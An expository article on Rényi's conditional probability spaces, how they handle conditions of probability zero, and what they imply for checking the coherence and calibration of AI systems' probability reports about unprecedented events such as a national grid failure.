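# Rényi's conditional probability spaces and AI probability reports on conditions of probability zero

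## Conditional probability, and why a zero condition breaks it

Conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another event happens. Textbooks usually compute it by dividing the probability that both events happen by the probability of the second, and the division fails when the second event has probability zero. In 1955 the Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi published a theory of "conditional probability spaces", in which conditional probability is the starting point and does not depend on that division.

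This difficulty can arise in practice when a planner asks an artificial intelligence (AI) system how likely hospitals are to keep their power for a week if a country's whole electricity grid fails. If the system gives the grid failure probability zero, or if nobody has ever observed one, the textbook method has no sound basis for an answer. Rényi's theory allows such questions to have answers. No published work appears to apply it to the answers of AI systems, so any such application is an inference from the mathematics and not a tested method.

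### Events, measures and the ratio formula

The standard account of probability comes from Kolmogorov (1950), *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*, the English translation of a 1933 German monograph. It starts with the set of all possible outcomes, such as the six faces for one roll of a die. An event is a set of outcomes, so "odd" is the set of 1, 3 and 5. A probability measure assigns every event a number that is zero or more, and assigns the whole set the number 1. If two events exclude each other, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. A further axiom extends this addition rule to infinite sequences of mutually exclusive events.

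Kolmogorov linked probabilities to experience through frequency. Over many repetitions of an experiment, the share of trials in which an event occurs will almost certainly be close to its probability. He also warned that an event with probability zero can still be possible. Such an event is called a null event.

The conditional probability of A given C, written P(A|C), is for Kolmogorov a quotient:

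P(A|C) = P(A and C) / P(C), provided that P(C) is above zero.

This is the ratio formula. C is the condition, the event we assume to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of the probability that a die lands 1, given that it lands odd. The event "1 and odd" has probability 1/6 and "odd" has probability 1/2, so the answer is 1/3. The formula discards every outcome outside C and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1.

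Now let P(C) be zero. The event "A and C" lies inside C, so its probability is also zero, and the formula gives 0/0. Written as a multiplication, the formula becomes P(A|C) × 0 = 0, which holds for any value of P(A|C) from 0 to 1, so the two unconditional probabilities don't determine P(A|C).

Very small probabilities cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose an AI system assigns probability 0.00002 to a grid failure and 0.00001 to a grid failure in which the hospitals keep their power. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.5, but if both figures are accurate only to the nearest 0.00001, the correct ratio could be between 0.2 and 1.

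### Does a null condition deserve an answer?

In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (2003), the philosopher Alan Hájek rejects the view that the ratio formula defines conditional probability, so that none exists where the formula gives no value. He argues that people had the concept of "the probability of A, given C" long before anyone wrote down a formula for it, so the formula is an analysis of that concept and may be a poor one. If an infinitely fine dart lands at random on the line from 0 to 1, with no part of the line favoured, the probability that it lands on any given point is zero, because a point has no length. Given that the dart has landed on either 1/4 or 3/4, the probability that it landed on 1/4 is surely 1/2, but the ratio formula gives 0/0.

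Defenders of the formula have replied that a rational person never gives probability zero to a genuine possibility. But if probabilities are ordinary numbers, some points on a line must get zero. At most one of a set of mutually exclusive events can have probability above 1/2, at most two can have probability above 1/3, and so on. We could therefore list all the events with positive probability, and no list can include every point on a line. Infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number, avoid this problem. The dart then has some infinitesimal chance of hitting 1/4 or 3/4 and half that chance of hitting 1/4, so the ratio is 1/2. Hájek objects that nobody can specify which infinitesimal it is. This is a serious defect if someone has to write the probability down and give it to a decision-maker. Kolmogorov's own remedy was a more elaborate definition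 in which the probability depends on the outcome of a whole experiment and not on one isolated event.

Hájek also claims that conditional probabilities have answers when the evidence has already excluded the condition. Someone who has seen a die land odd gives "even" probability zero, but on this view should still give "even, given even" probability 1. Easwaran disagrees in *Conditional Probabilities*, arguing that "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy then someone else did" sounds right only because the speaker could be wrong about the assassination. Once a possibility is completely eliminated, Easwaran argues, nobody will ever learn that it is true or plan around it, so a probability conditional on it has no clear use. This is a good objection in the die case but a much weaker one for the grid failure, because a system can give such an event probability zero when no evidence has excluded it, and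 the planner is asking because it might happen.

### What an AI probability report is

An AI probability report is a number that an AI system supplies as the probability of an event, with or without a condition. The system may state the number in its answer, as in "about 30%", or a user may compute it from the system's output probabilities. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Suppose a model answering a yes-or-no question assigns 0.12 to "yes", 0.28 to "no", and the rest to other tokens. Between these two answers, "yes" has a probability of 0.12 out of 0.40, or 0.3. This figure may differ from the one in the model's written answer. It is also a probability that the model will write "yes", and we need evidence to read it as the probability that hospitals will keep their power.

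The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed a meaning for such numbers that doesn't depend on frequencies. As Hájek describes it, a person's probability for an event is the price they consider fair for a bet that pays 1 unit if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. This reading applies to an AI system even if it has no money. A report of 0.3 means that 0.3 units is a fair price for such a bet.

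To get a conditional report, a user can obtain two unconditional reports and divide them, but the division is undefined if the condition has probability zero. The user can also ask directly how likely the hospitals are to keep their power if the whole grid fails. The system will usually return a number, whatever probability it gives to the grid failure, though this is no evidence that the number is a good one. One can properly estimate a conditional probability before estimating the probability of its condition. Hájek quotes the philosopher Dorothy Edgington, who says it would be absurd to demand that a person deciding whether to do something work out how likely the action is before judging its consequences. Engineers likewise estimate how long a generator will run without mains power before anyone has estimated the chance of a blackout.

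### Rényi's idea and where it came from

Rényi took conditional probabilities as basic. A Rényi space is a family of probability measures, one for each permitted condition, with a product rule that relates them. *Axioms for Conditional Probability Spaces* (Csorgo, 1961) proves that the theory contains Kolmogorov's as a special case. If we start with any ordinary probability measure, permit every condition with probability above zero, and apply the ratio formula, the result satisfies Rényi's axioms. A Rényi space may also permit conditions that have probability zero relative to the whole set of outcomes. For the dart, it can contain one measure for the entire line and another that gives the points 1/4 and 3/4 a probability of 1/2 each. The value of 1/2 is then part of the model, so somebody has to supply it instead of calculating it by division.

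According to Csorgo, Rényi's motive was the appearance of measures of infinite total size in statistical mechanics, mathematical statistics and number theory. For example, no ordinary probability measure makes all whole numbers from 1 upwards equally likely. The probabilities must add up to 1, but they add up to infinity if each number has the same positive probability, and to zero if each has probability zero. Giving every number a weight of 1 still allows conditional probabilities to be calculated. If the chosen number is from 1 to 10, the conditional probability that it is a multiple of 3 is 3/10, because three of those ten numbers are multiples of 3.

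Taraldsen and Lindqvist (2016), in *Conditional probability and improper priors*, give the general form of this calculation. Any condition whose size is finite and above zero is admissible, and the probability of A given that condition is the size of the overlap divided by the size of the condition. Doubling every weight leaves this probability unchanged because the factor cancels. This is the ratio formula with sizes in place of probabilities, and it is still undefined when the condition has size zero. A single infinite measure therefore does not solve the problem of the dart. Solving it requires Rényi's more general axioms of 1955, which allow different conditions to have their own measures.

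Bayesian statisticians start from a "prior" distribution and revise it as data arrive, and some have used infinite measures as priors. According to *Improper posteriors are not improper* (Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist, 2017), the statistician Dennis Lindley based a 1965 textbook on Rényi's theory but retracted the idea in 1973, after other statisticians had derived paradoxes from such priors. Taraldsen and Lindqvist attribute some of the contradictions to applying the usual rules of calculation, unaltered, to infinite measures.

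Hájek suggests that those who axiomatised conditional probability, including Rényi, were concerned above all with conditions of probability zero. Csorgo's thesis, completed six years after Rényi's paper and devoted entirely to the theory, is better evidence of Rényi's own aims, and Taraldsen's *Conditional probability in Rényi spaces* (2019) describes them the same way. Cooke's *A result in renyi's conditional probability theory with application to subjective probability* (1983) is a closer precedent for questions about catastrophes, and its four references include a book on thermonuclear war.

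The idea that conditional probability is the basic notion predates Rényi's axioms. In *Probability Introduction Ch I*, the opening of a 1921 treatise, the economist Keynes described probability as a relation between a conclusion and premisses, so that the conclusion is probable only relative to them. Csorgo reports that Rényi named Keynes and six other forerunners, none of whom had built on measure theory. Kolmogorov had reportedly proposed the same approach in a Moscow lecture but never published it. De Finetti and the philosopher Karl Popper also belong to this tradition, although the works that Hájek cites appeared after 1955. Popper's 1959 system has a multiplication axiom that matches Rényi's product rule. De Finetti held that every evaluation of probability is conditional on the evaluator's information.

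Easwaran accepts de Finetti's observation but doubts that it makes conditional probability basic. A person's psychology, or the set-up of an experiment, is background that determines which probability measure applies, not an event with its own probability. In AI reports, the model's version is background, while the grid failure is a condition. Two models that give different answers about the hospitals disagree as two engineers might, but if one model's answers cannot be reconciled with one another, its own reports are at fault.

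### Coherent and calibrated reports

A set of reports is coherent if a single Rényi space could produce all of them. Reports are calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, about three in ten of the events that a system gives probability 0.3 should happen. Calibration for conditional reports counts only the cases in which the condition came true.

Neither property guarantees the other. Suppose two systems report every day on whether it will rain, in a place where it rains on half the days.

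| System | Report for "rain" | Report for "dry" | Coherent? | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 every day | 0.1 every day | Yes | No |
| B | 0.5 every day | 1 on days that turn out dry, 0 on days that turn out wet | No | Yes |

System A's probabilities add up to 1, as they must, but when it gives rain a probability of 0.9, it rains only half the time. Events that System B gives a probability of 0.5 happen half the time, those it gives 1 always happen, and those it gives 0 never happen. But on every dry day it gives rain 0.5 and dry weather 1, which no probability measure allows.

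We can therefore ask whether Rényi's framework can make AI reports on null conditions coherent, and whether it can make them calibrated. Anyone with the reports can check their coherence from the numbers alone. Calibration depends on outcomes, and if a grid failure never happens, there are no outcomes to compare with the probabilities reported conditional on it.

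## Deciding whether the condition really has probability zero

A reported probability of zero can have several causes, which call for different responses. The condition may contradict itself, known facts may exclude it, or the system may have rounded a small number down. The questions in the table sort conditions into five kinds, and the first question answered "yes" determines the kind. The table builds on distinctions that Hájek and Easwaran draw, and adds rounding and omission because AI systems are prone to both.

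| Question | If yes, the condition is | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the wording contradict itself? | impossible | The whole grid fails while part of it still supplies power | Rewrite the condition |
| Do known facts exclude it? | ruled out | The whole grid failed last Sunday, though the logs show normal supply | Ask from the information available before Sunday |
| Does it require one exact value of a continuous quantity? | null but possible | A grid failure lasts exactly 50 hours | Use a range, or state where the probabilities for the exact value come from |
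| Does the zero go away with more decimal places or a longer list of scenarios? | rounded away or left out | The system prints 0.00, or its model covers only regional failures | Ask for more digits, or extend the model |
| Is it possible, with a small positive probability, but without precedent? | unobserved | A country's first complete grid failure | Gather evidence about what would follow |

### Impossible conditions and conditions already ruled out

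A question conditional on an impossible event has no useful answer. The probability of C given C should be 1, but every probability measure gives an impossible event probability 0. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, notes that Popper's axioms avoid this conflict by giving every statement probability 1 conditional on a contradiction. A planner couldn't use the resulting report, because it would give probability 1 both to the hospitals keeping their power and to their losing it.

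Hájek and Easwaran disagree about whether conditional probabilities are still defined for a condition already ruled out, such as "even" for a die that has landed odd. Easwaran holds that someone who has to give up a settled belief does so first, and then uses the conditional probabilities from their revised beliefs.

A planner can do the same with an AI system. To ask what a grid failure last Sunday would have meant for the hospitals, the planner leaves Sunday's logs out of the prompt, so that the failure is possible again. This works only if the system has no other information about Sunday.

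### Exact values

The length of a power failure is a continuous quantity, so a model will normally give "exactly 50 hours" probability zero even though a failure could last that long. In practice the difficulty is often easy to avoid. Myrvold (2014), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, observes that any real experiment can distinguish only finitely many outcomes, and that a laboratory notebook can record only finitely many. An entry of "50 hours" in a grid operator's log probably means something like 49.5 to 50.5 hours. That range has a positive probability in any sensible model, so the ratio formula applies.

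Some exact conditions can be used as they are. In an example Myrvold adapts from Thomas Bayes, a ball lands at random on a square table with sides of length 1, at a distance x from the left edge. A second ball then lands at random. Given x, the probability that the second ball lands to the left of the first is x. Every exact value of x has probability zero, but the answer follows from the set-up without dividing by that probability. Many conditions of probability zero come with no such set-up, and Myrvold asks anyone who uses them to state which conditions they allow and how they obtain the conditional probabilities.

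### Why catastrophes are rarely null events

The condition "the whole grid fails next year" covers a wide range of outcomes rather than one exact value, because the failure could begin at any hour, have any of several causes and last for minutes or weeks. The same is true of a pandemic or the collapse of a dam. Nothing in the mathematics forces the probability of such an event to be zero. If a system reports zero, the likely explanation is rounding or omission. Correcting that gives a small positive probability, so the ratio formula is defined, but nobody has observed the event and the planner lacks evidence about it.

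Rounding can distort a small probability in either direction. Jev, a model made by TypeSafe, answers yes-or-no questions with a probability instead of text, in steps of 0.01. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, examined 2.4 million of its answers and found no zeros. Its average answer to any question is therefore at least 0.01, so it cannot be calibrated for an event that occurs in fewer than one case in a hundred. Language models that write out their probabilities can round even more coarsely. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), earlier researchers found that these models mostly state confidence levels in multiples of 5%. A model that kept strictly to those steps would have to round a one-in-a-million probability to 0% or 5%.

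If a scenario is missing from the model, somebody has to add it, along with the ways it could happen. For example, a model of regional failures cannot represent a national one, and giving its probabilities to more decimal places will not change that.

Past records provide little evidence about the probability of a condition that has never been observed. Suppose that a complete grid failure has the same probability every year, independently of other years. If that probability is 1 in 100, a country has about a 60% chance of going 50 years without a failure. If it is 1 in a million, the chance is nearly 100%. Fifty years without a failure therefore favour the smaller probability by less than two to one, although the two probabilities differ by a factor of 10,000.

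### Dividing two tiny numbers

Let C be the grid failure and A the event that the hospitals keep their power for a week. Suppose the correct values are P(C) = 0.000001 and P(A and C) = 0.0000003. The ratio formula then gives P(A|C) = 0.3. The next table shows what a user would get if the same two numbers were reported in different ways.

| Reporting | P(C) | P(A and C) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
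| Seven decimal places | 0.0000010 | 0.0000003 | 0.3 |
| Six decimal places | 0.000001 | 0.000000 | 0 |
| Five decimal places | 0.00000 | 0.00000 | undefined |
| Nothing below 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

The last row is the most misleading because its answer looks normal. The system would also assign probability 0.01 to the event that the grid fails and the hospitals lose power, so this ratio would be 1 as well.

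Printing the numbers exactly does not solve the problem if they are slightly wrong. An error of 0.0000002 in P(A and C) could make that probability 0.0000001 or 0.0000005, and the ratio would be 0.1 or 0.5. A planner might buy more generators in one case and not in the other. The error in the ratio equals the error in the numerator divided by P(C), so a condition with probability one in a million magnifies the error a million times. If P(C) were 0.1, the same error would change the ratio by only 0.000002.

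If a system makes both numbers ten times too large, the errors cancel and the ratio is still 0.3. But a user who asks for the two numbers separately has little reason to expect the errors to cancel. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked language models for the probabilities of related events in stock-market data, then calculated how much a bettor could be sure of winning from the inconsistencies. They found substantial inconsistency, which irrelevant details in the question could increase tenfold.

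It is better to ask for P(A|C) directly. The answer depends on things like how much fuel the hospitals store, how often they test their generators and whether tankers can refuel without mains electricity, not on how likely a grid failure is. If someone later needs P(A and C), they can multiply P(A|C) by P(C), which shrinks any error in P(A|C) because P(C) is tiny. With P(C) fixed at one in a million, an error of 0.1 in P(A|C) changes the product by only 0.0000001.

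*Latent Coherence* (Potash 2026) provides a little experimental support for this advice. Potash gave seven language models short sets of records, such as the inspection log of a faulty machine. In separate questions, he asked each model for the probability of an event, the probability of each hidden state that might explain it, and the probability of the event given each state. In the 16 cases where DeepSeek V4-Pro's answers were most inconsistent, its odds for the hidden states were typically wrong by a factor of about 2.9, and its odds for the event given each state by a factor of about 1.9. This is a small sample from one model, and asking directly for a conditional probability does not give a system evidence it lacks.

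### Whether a model can avoid zeros altogether

Hájek's "Four Horn theorem" shows that ordinary, precise probabilities cannot be positive for every possibility once there are enough possibilities. So forbidding zeros, a natural response to all this, cannot always work. Philosophers call that policy regularity.

1. Take a set of mutually exclusive possibilities that is too large to list, even in an infinite list. The points where an infinitely fine dart could land form such a set, which mathematicians call uncountable.
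2. We could list all the possibilities with ordinary positive probability, by the counting argument given earlier for points on a line.
3. Uncountably many possibilities are left over. Each of them has probability zero, an infinitesimal probability, or no probability at all. If we could list each of these three groups, we could merge the lists into one, so at least one group must be uncountable.
4. Vague probabilities bring trouble of their own. Hájek represents a vague opinion as a set of precise probability functions that disagree. Suppose that two of them give an event D probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5. If both give 0.1 to another event that excludes D, they give "D or the other event" 0.5 and 0.6. Every event that excludes D therefore leads to a disagreement, either about that event or about its combination with D. If too few events exclude D, the same argument works with "not D". Vagueness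 about one event thus spreads to uncountably many.

The four horns are zero, infinitesimal, missing and vague probabilities, and any assignment of probabilities over such a set has uncountably many of at least one type.

The theorem does not require a model with a finite list of scenarios to give any of them probability zero. A system that considers twenty kinds of power failure can give all twenty a positive probability. But Hájek adds that the model gives no probability at all to the uncountably many propositions outside its list, which for a planner are the scenarios it leaves out.

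Hájek argues that conditional probabilities can exist even when the condition has not been assigned a probability. Most people will say that a fair coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads if a stranger called Joe tosses it, though they have no idea whether he will. Easwaran answers that someone who has never considered a proposition has no opinion conditional on it either, but there is one they ought to form. This matters for AI systems because a model that leaves out a national grid failure contains no hidden answer about the hospitals. Someone must describe the failure before asking what follows from it.

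### Arguments for giving every possibility a positive probability

Easwaran (2014) rejects the main arguments for regularity. One is that nobody could learn from an event with probability zero, since the ratio formula would leave all their new probabilities undefined. But this is an objection to the formula, and accounts such as Popper's and Rényi's allow conditional probabilities without it.

The argument from stubbornness is more troubling. Suppose a system gives a grid failure probability zero and then learns that several major power lines have gone down. If this news had a positive probability beforehand, the failure still has probability zero afterwards, because "failure and news" cannot be more probable than "failure", and more evidence of this kind will not change that. Easwaran replies that evidence which itself had probability zero can raise the probability of a null event, and that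 infinitesimal probabilities have the same limitation. This is a good defence of zeros for exact points on a dartboard, but not for the grid, where the warning signs are ordinary events with positive probability and a mistaken zero would make the system ignore them.

In the argument from betting, a person gives the grid failure probability zero and so regards zero as a fair price for a bet that pays 1 if the grid fails. If they sell the bet at that price, they could lose money but could not gain any. Easwaran answers that when the expected gain is exactly zero, the mere possibility of a loss can be reason enough to refuse to sell.

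Others object that zero ought to mean "impossible", since otherwise a possible event would seem no more likely than a contradiction. Easwaran answers that conditional probabilities distinguish the two, since given that one or the other is true, the possible event has probability 1 and the contradiction 0. This solution may have a drawback. Thong (2025) proves in *Not staying regular?* that a group of claims about ordinary-number probabilities, conditional probabilities and comparative confidence is inconsistent with a plausible claim about lotteries over the whole numbers, so defenders must give up at least one of them.

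Replacing the zeros with infinitesimals also has drawbacks. In *Symmetry arguments against regular probability*, Parker (2018) defends examples in which regularity would force perfectly similar events to have different probabilities. In *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, Pruss (2021) proposes a compromise that keeps ordinary probabilities but uses a measure that is positive for "enough" of the events scientists meet.

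This compromise suits catastrophe planning. Anyone building a model should give each listed scenario a positive probability, and leave some for "none of these". But a positive probability may not be based on evidence. Suppose a programmer removes the zeros by giving 0.0000001 to every combination of events missing from the data. "Grid fails, hospitals keep power" and "grid fails, hospitals lose power" each get 0.0000001, so the ratio formula gives a probability of 0.5 that the hospitals keep power if the grid fails. This figure comes entirely from the programmer's default and would be the same if the hospitals had no generators.

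### Why language models give every finite text a positive probability

Early language models had the same problem. A model that only counts word sequences in its training text gives probability zero to any sentence containing a sequence that isn't in that text. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* (1996) gives the example "Moby read a book". A speech recogniser that relied on such a model would get this sentence wrong every time. Researchers therefore "smoothed" the counts, which removed the zeros and was also meant to make the other probabilities more accurate.

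In modern language models the positive probabilities usually come from a formula called softmax. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token k = exp(score of k) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens.

The exponential function, exp, is positive for every number, so every token gets a positive probability, however low its score. With three tokens and scores of 2, 0 and −10, the probabilities are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.000005. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so every finite text also gets a positive probability. An endless text can have probability zero. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) compares this case with endless tosses of a fair coin, where each complete sequence of heads and tails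 has probability zero.

A language model therefore has a conditional probability for the next token after any finite text, including a description of a grid failure that has never happened. It computes this probability directly, without dividing by the probability of the description. But the softmax formula makes the result positive whatever the model has learned. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that softmax models give some probability even to token sequences that split words in ways their own tokenizers never would.

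The smallest probabilities are also the least reliable. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) attributes incoherent output to the unreliable "tail" of unlikely words, which developers often suppress when generating text. More training data may not fix this. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) argues that as models grow and train on more text, that text will keep including new rare phenomena that appear only once. The training data may contain no examples of an unprecedented catastrophe, in which case training leaves the conditional answer largely undetermined.

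Even the model's own tiny probabilities are hard to measure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) compares methods for estimating how often a model will produce a rare output. Some methods frequently returned zero for the rarest outputs, and another overestimated their probabilities. A user could therefore see an estimate of zero when the model's probability is positive.

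A system that avoids zeros can also give inconsistent answers. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Jev about texts to which exactly one of three labels applied. All 4,320 of its yes-or-no answers lay between 0.01 and 0.99, but when they asked about the three labels separately, the probabilities added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1. In Potash's tests of language models, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed by less than two percentage points on average from the values implied by their conditional answers. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies, which persisted when he reworded the questions. In every model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors. Potash used only questions whose correct answers, including the probabilities of the hidden states, lay between 0.1 and 0.9, so even the best of these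 results may not hold for a condition with a probability of one in a million.

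## Rényi's axioms and which conditions they allow

The ratio formula fails when the condition has probability zero under a model, as when a continuous quantity takes an exact value. Rényi's 1955 axioms allow conditional probabilities in these cases.

### The three axioms

A Rényi space has outcomes and events, as in Kolmogorov's theory. The modeller also chooses a class of permitted conditions, which can be any non-empty collection of events that satisfies the axioms. P(A|C) is defined for every event A, but only if C is a permitted condition. Csorgo points out that the class may contain a single event or every event except the impossible one.

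1. No conditional probability is negative, and every permitted condition has probability 1 given itself: P(A|C) ≥ 0 and P(C|C) = 1.
2. Under any one condition, the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up: P(A1 or A2 or ...|C) = P(A1|C) + P(A2|C) + ... This holds for infinite sequences of events as well as finite ones, a property called countable additivity.
3. If C and "B and C" are both permitted, then P(A|B and C) × P(B|C) = P(A and B|C). This is the product rule.

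The product rule connects probabilities under different conditions. Suppose C is a severe winter storm, B is a failure of the whole grid, and A is the event that the hospitals keep their power for a week. If P(B|C) is 0.02 and P(A|B and C) is 0.3, then P(A and B|C) must be 0.006.

### What follows from the axioms

Outcomes outside the condition do not affect a conditional probability. To prove this, set C equal to B in the product rule. "B and B" is B, so the rule becomes P(A|B) × P(B|B) = P(A and B|B). Since P(B|B) is 1, P(A|B) = P(A and B|B).

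The empty set, the event that contains no outcomes, is never a permitted condition. The second axiom gives it probability 0 under every condition, because adding it to another event leaves that event unchanged. But the first axiom would require it to have probability 1 given itself.

The total probability rule lets us calculate a probability by splitting the condition into cases. Suppose that B1, B2 and so on are mutually exclusive and together cover C, and that each "Bk and C" is permitted. Then

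P(A|C) = P(A|B1 and C) × P(B1|C) + P(A|B2 and C) × P(B2|C) + ...

By the product rule, each term on the right is the probability, given C, that A and one of the cases both happen. By the second axiom, these probabilities add up to P(A|C).

This rule also applies when C is a null event. Suppose a model gives a grid failure probability zero but allows it as a condition. Given a failure, the probability that it happens in winter is 0.4. Hospitals keep their power with probability 0.2 if the failure is in winter and 0.5 otherwise. The probability that they keep their power given a failure is therefore 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.38. If an AI system reported 0.3 for the last probability alongside the other numbers, it would break Rényi's axioms, and we could detect the error without knowing how likely a grid failure is.

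The total probability rule gives a weighted average, so the answer must lie between the lowest and highest values for the separate cases, here 0.2 and 0.5. This requirement is called conglomerability. Rényi's axioms guarantee it for any finite or infinite list of cases, provided all the conditions involved are permitted.

Csorgo also proves that the ratio between the probabilities of two events is the same under two conditions if both events lie inside each condition, their probabilities are positive, and the overlap of the conditions is permitted. For example, if a storm is twice as likely as a cyberattack to be the cause of a national grid failure, learning that the cause was one of these two leaves the odds at two to one.

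Finally, when P(B|C) is above zero, we can divide both sides of the product rule by it:

P(A|B and C) = P(A and B|C) / P(B|C).

In Rényi's theory, whenever P(B|C) is positive, even if it is only one in a million, P(A|B and C) must equal P(A and B|C) / P(B|C), which is the ratio formula applied within C.

Makinson (2011), in *Conditional Probability in the Light of Qualitative Belief Change*, reports an objection to the ratio formula from Jonny Blamey. If an event happens after we gave it a very low probability, we may have reason to doubt our initial probabilities, which the formula still uses. Makinson observes that this is a reason to revise our probabilities when we learn that the event has happened, but not when we merely suppose it to explore its consequences. A planner who asks what would follow from a grid failure is supposing it. If the grid does fail, the planner should reconsider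 the model before relying on its other numbers.

### When the product rule reads 0 = 0

If P(B|C) is zero, then P(A and B|C) is also zero, and the product rule becomes P(A|B and C) × 0 = 0. Any value of P(A|B and C) satisfies this equation, as with the ratio formula. In this case, Csorgo writes, the measure for C and the measure for "B and C" are "compatible without any restriction".

For example, suppose a model gives probability zero to a grid failure next year if the year is an ordinary one for the country, with no war or invasion. One modeller adds a 0.3 probability that the hospitals keep their power if the grid fails in an ordinary year, and another adds 0.9. Both extended models can satisfy all three axioms.

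*A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) traces the ambiguity to the fact that a probability measure cannot distinguish a null event from the empty set. Both have probability zero, as does every part of the null event. The measure for C therefore contains no information about which outcomes inside a null event are more likely.

The axioms allow an answer about the hospitals but do not supply one. Makinson warns that choosing values for null conditions in a principled way can be difficult, and may involve more arbitrary decisions than approximating the null event by a series of events with positive probability. This is a drawback of Rényi's approach. But as the winter example showed, the values for different null conditions still have to be consistent, so a modeller cannot choose each independently.

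### The narrower theory of 1970

Rényi's 1970 book contains a more restrictive version of the theory. As Taraldsen and Lindqvist explain, it requires the permitted conditions to form a "bunch". A bunch excludes the empty set, contains "B or C" whenever it contains B and C, and has a sequence of members that together cover every outcome. The book also requires P(B|C) to be positive whenever B lies inside C and both are permitted.

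It follows that all the conditional probabilities come from a single measure, which may have infinite total size. The proof builds this measure from the conditional probabilities:

1. Choose any permitted condition, call it D, and set its size to 1.
2. For any other permitted condition B, the event "D or B" is also permitted. Let the size of B be P(B|D or B) / P(D|D or B). The positivity requirement guarantees that this does not involve division by zero.
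3. If an event A lies inside a permitted condition B, let its size be P(A|B) times the size of B. By the product rule, every permitted B that contains A gives the same answer.
4. Cut any other event into pieces that each fit inside a permitted condition, and add up their sizes.

Step 3 implies that P(A|B) is the size of A divided by the size of B. Starting from a different D multiplies every size by the same number, which cancels in this division. The measure is therefore unique up to scale.

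The uniform distribution on the whole line is an example. Given that a point lies in an interval of finite length, the probability that it lies in a particular part of the interval is that part's share of the length. Let D be the interval from 0 to 1, and B the interval from 5 to 8. Together they have length 4, so step 2 gives B a size of 3/4 divided by 1/4, which is 3. If D is instead the interval from 0 to 2, the size of B is 3/5 divided by 2/5, or 1.5. All the other sizes are halved too, so both measures are length in different units.

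*Statistics with improper posteriors* (Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist, 2018) describes a practical use of this idea. A statistician can estimate a distribution of infinite total size from data on tropical butterflies by running a separate simulation on each of several intervals, then rescaling the results to fit together.

In the uniform example, the whole line cannot be a condition because its length is infinite. A single point such as 5 cannot be one either, because it has probability zero given the interval from 4 to 6. Likewise, if a model allows "an ordinary year" as a condition and gives a grid failure probability zero in such a year, the 1970 theory does not allow "an ordinary year in which the grid fails" as a condition. The 1970 theory's one-measure spaces work well when a catastrophe has a small positive probability, but only the 1955 theory allows conditioning on an event that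 has probability zero given a wider condition. In general, a 1955 space needs several measures in a definite order.

(The names can be confusing. Taraldsen and Lindqvist use "Renyi space" for the 1970 kind, and Rényi's book calls the 1955 kind "generalized".)

### Adding more conditions

A modeller may want to add to a short list of permitted conditions. If a new condition B lies inside a permitted condition C and P(B|C) is positive, the ratio formula determines all the probabilities given B. Csorgo proves that adding B satisfies the axioms as long as the overlap of C and D is permitted for every other permitted condition D that contains B and has P(B|D) positive. Otherwise, calculating from C and from D might give different probabilities given B.

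Another method adds the limit of a growing sequence of conditions. Suppose the permitted conditions are "the number is 1", "the number is 1 or 2", "the number is 1, 2 or 3", and so on, and we want to add "the number is any whole number from 1 upwards". Csorgo's theorem requires the product of the probabilities of each condition given the next to approach a number above zero. If every number has the same weight, these probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and their product shrinks to zero. We therefore can't add the new condition, which is the correct result because no countably additive probability measure makes all whole numbers equally likely. If each number has half the weight of the one before, the probabilities are 2/3, 6/7, 14/15 and so on. Their product approaches 1/2, so we can add the new condition.

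The freedom to choose any class of conditions also creates a problem. Suppose that a national grid failure can have only three causes, and that an AI system makes these reports:

- If the cause is a storm or a cyberattack, it is a storm with probability 2/3.
- If the cause is a cyberattack or an equipment fault, it is a cyberattack with probability 2/3.
- If the cause is an equipment fault or a storm, it is an equipment fault with probability 2/3.

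The first two reports make a storm twice as likely as a cyberattack, and a cyberattack twice as likely as an equipment fault. Together they imply that a storm is four times as likely as an equipment fault, but the third report makes it half as likely. The reports still satisfy Rényi's axioms if these three conditions are the only permitted ones, because none of the conditions lies inside another and so the product rule doesn't relate the reports to each other. They violate the axioms only when we add the condition "the cause is one of the three", because no probabilities given that condition fit all three reports.

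*First Steps Towards an Imprecise Poisson Process* (2019) points out that conditional probabilities can satisfy the axioms on a limited list of conditions and still be impossible to extend to all of them. To rule out such cases, the definition of coherent reports must also require the Rényi space that produces them to permit "B or C" as a condition whenever it permits both B and C as conditions. Sanfilippo (2012), in *From imprecise probability assessments to conditional probabilities with quasi additive classes*, uses "coherent" differently, to mean that no combination of bets is certain to lose money, where each bet is cancelled if its condition does not occur. The two definitions agree for any finite set of reports, because conditional probabilities on a class closed under "or" are always coherent in Sanfilippo's sense, and reports coherent in that sense can be extended to such a class.

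### Popper functions and full conditional probabilities

Halpern, in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, presents Popper's system as a theory of "Popper spaces", which satisfy a version of Rényi's axioms and have two further rules about conditions:

- Any event that contains a permitted condition is also permitted. If "the grid fails on Sunday" is a permitted condition, so is "the grid fails at the weekend".
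- If C is permitted and P(B|C) is positive, "B and C" is permitted.

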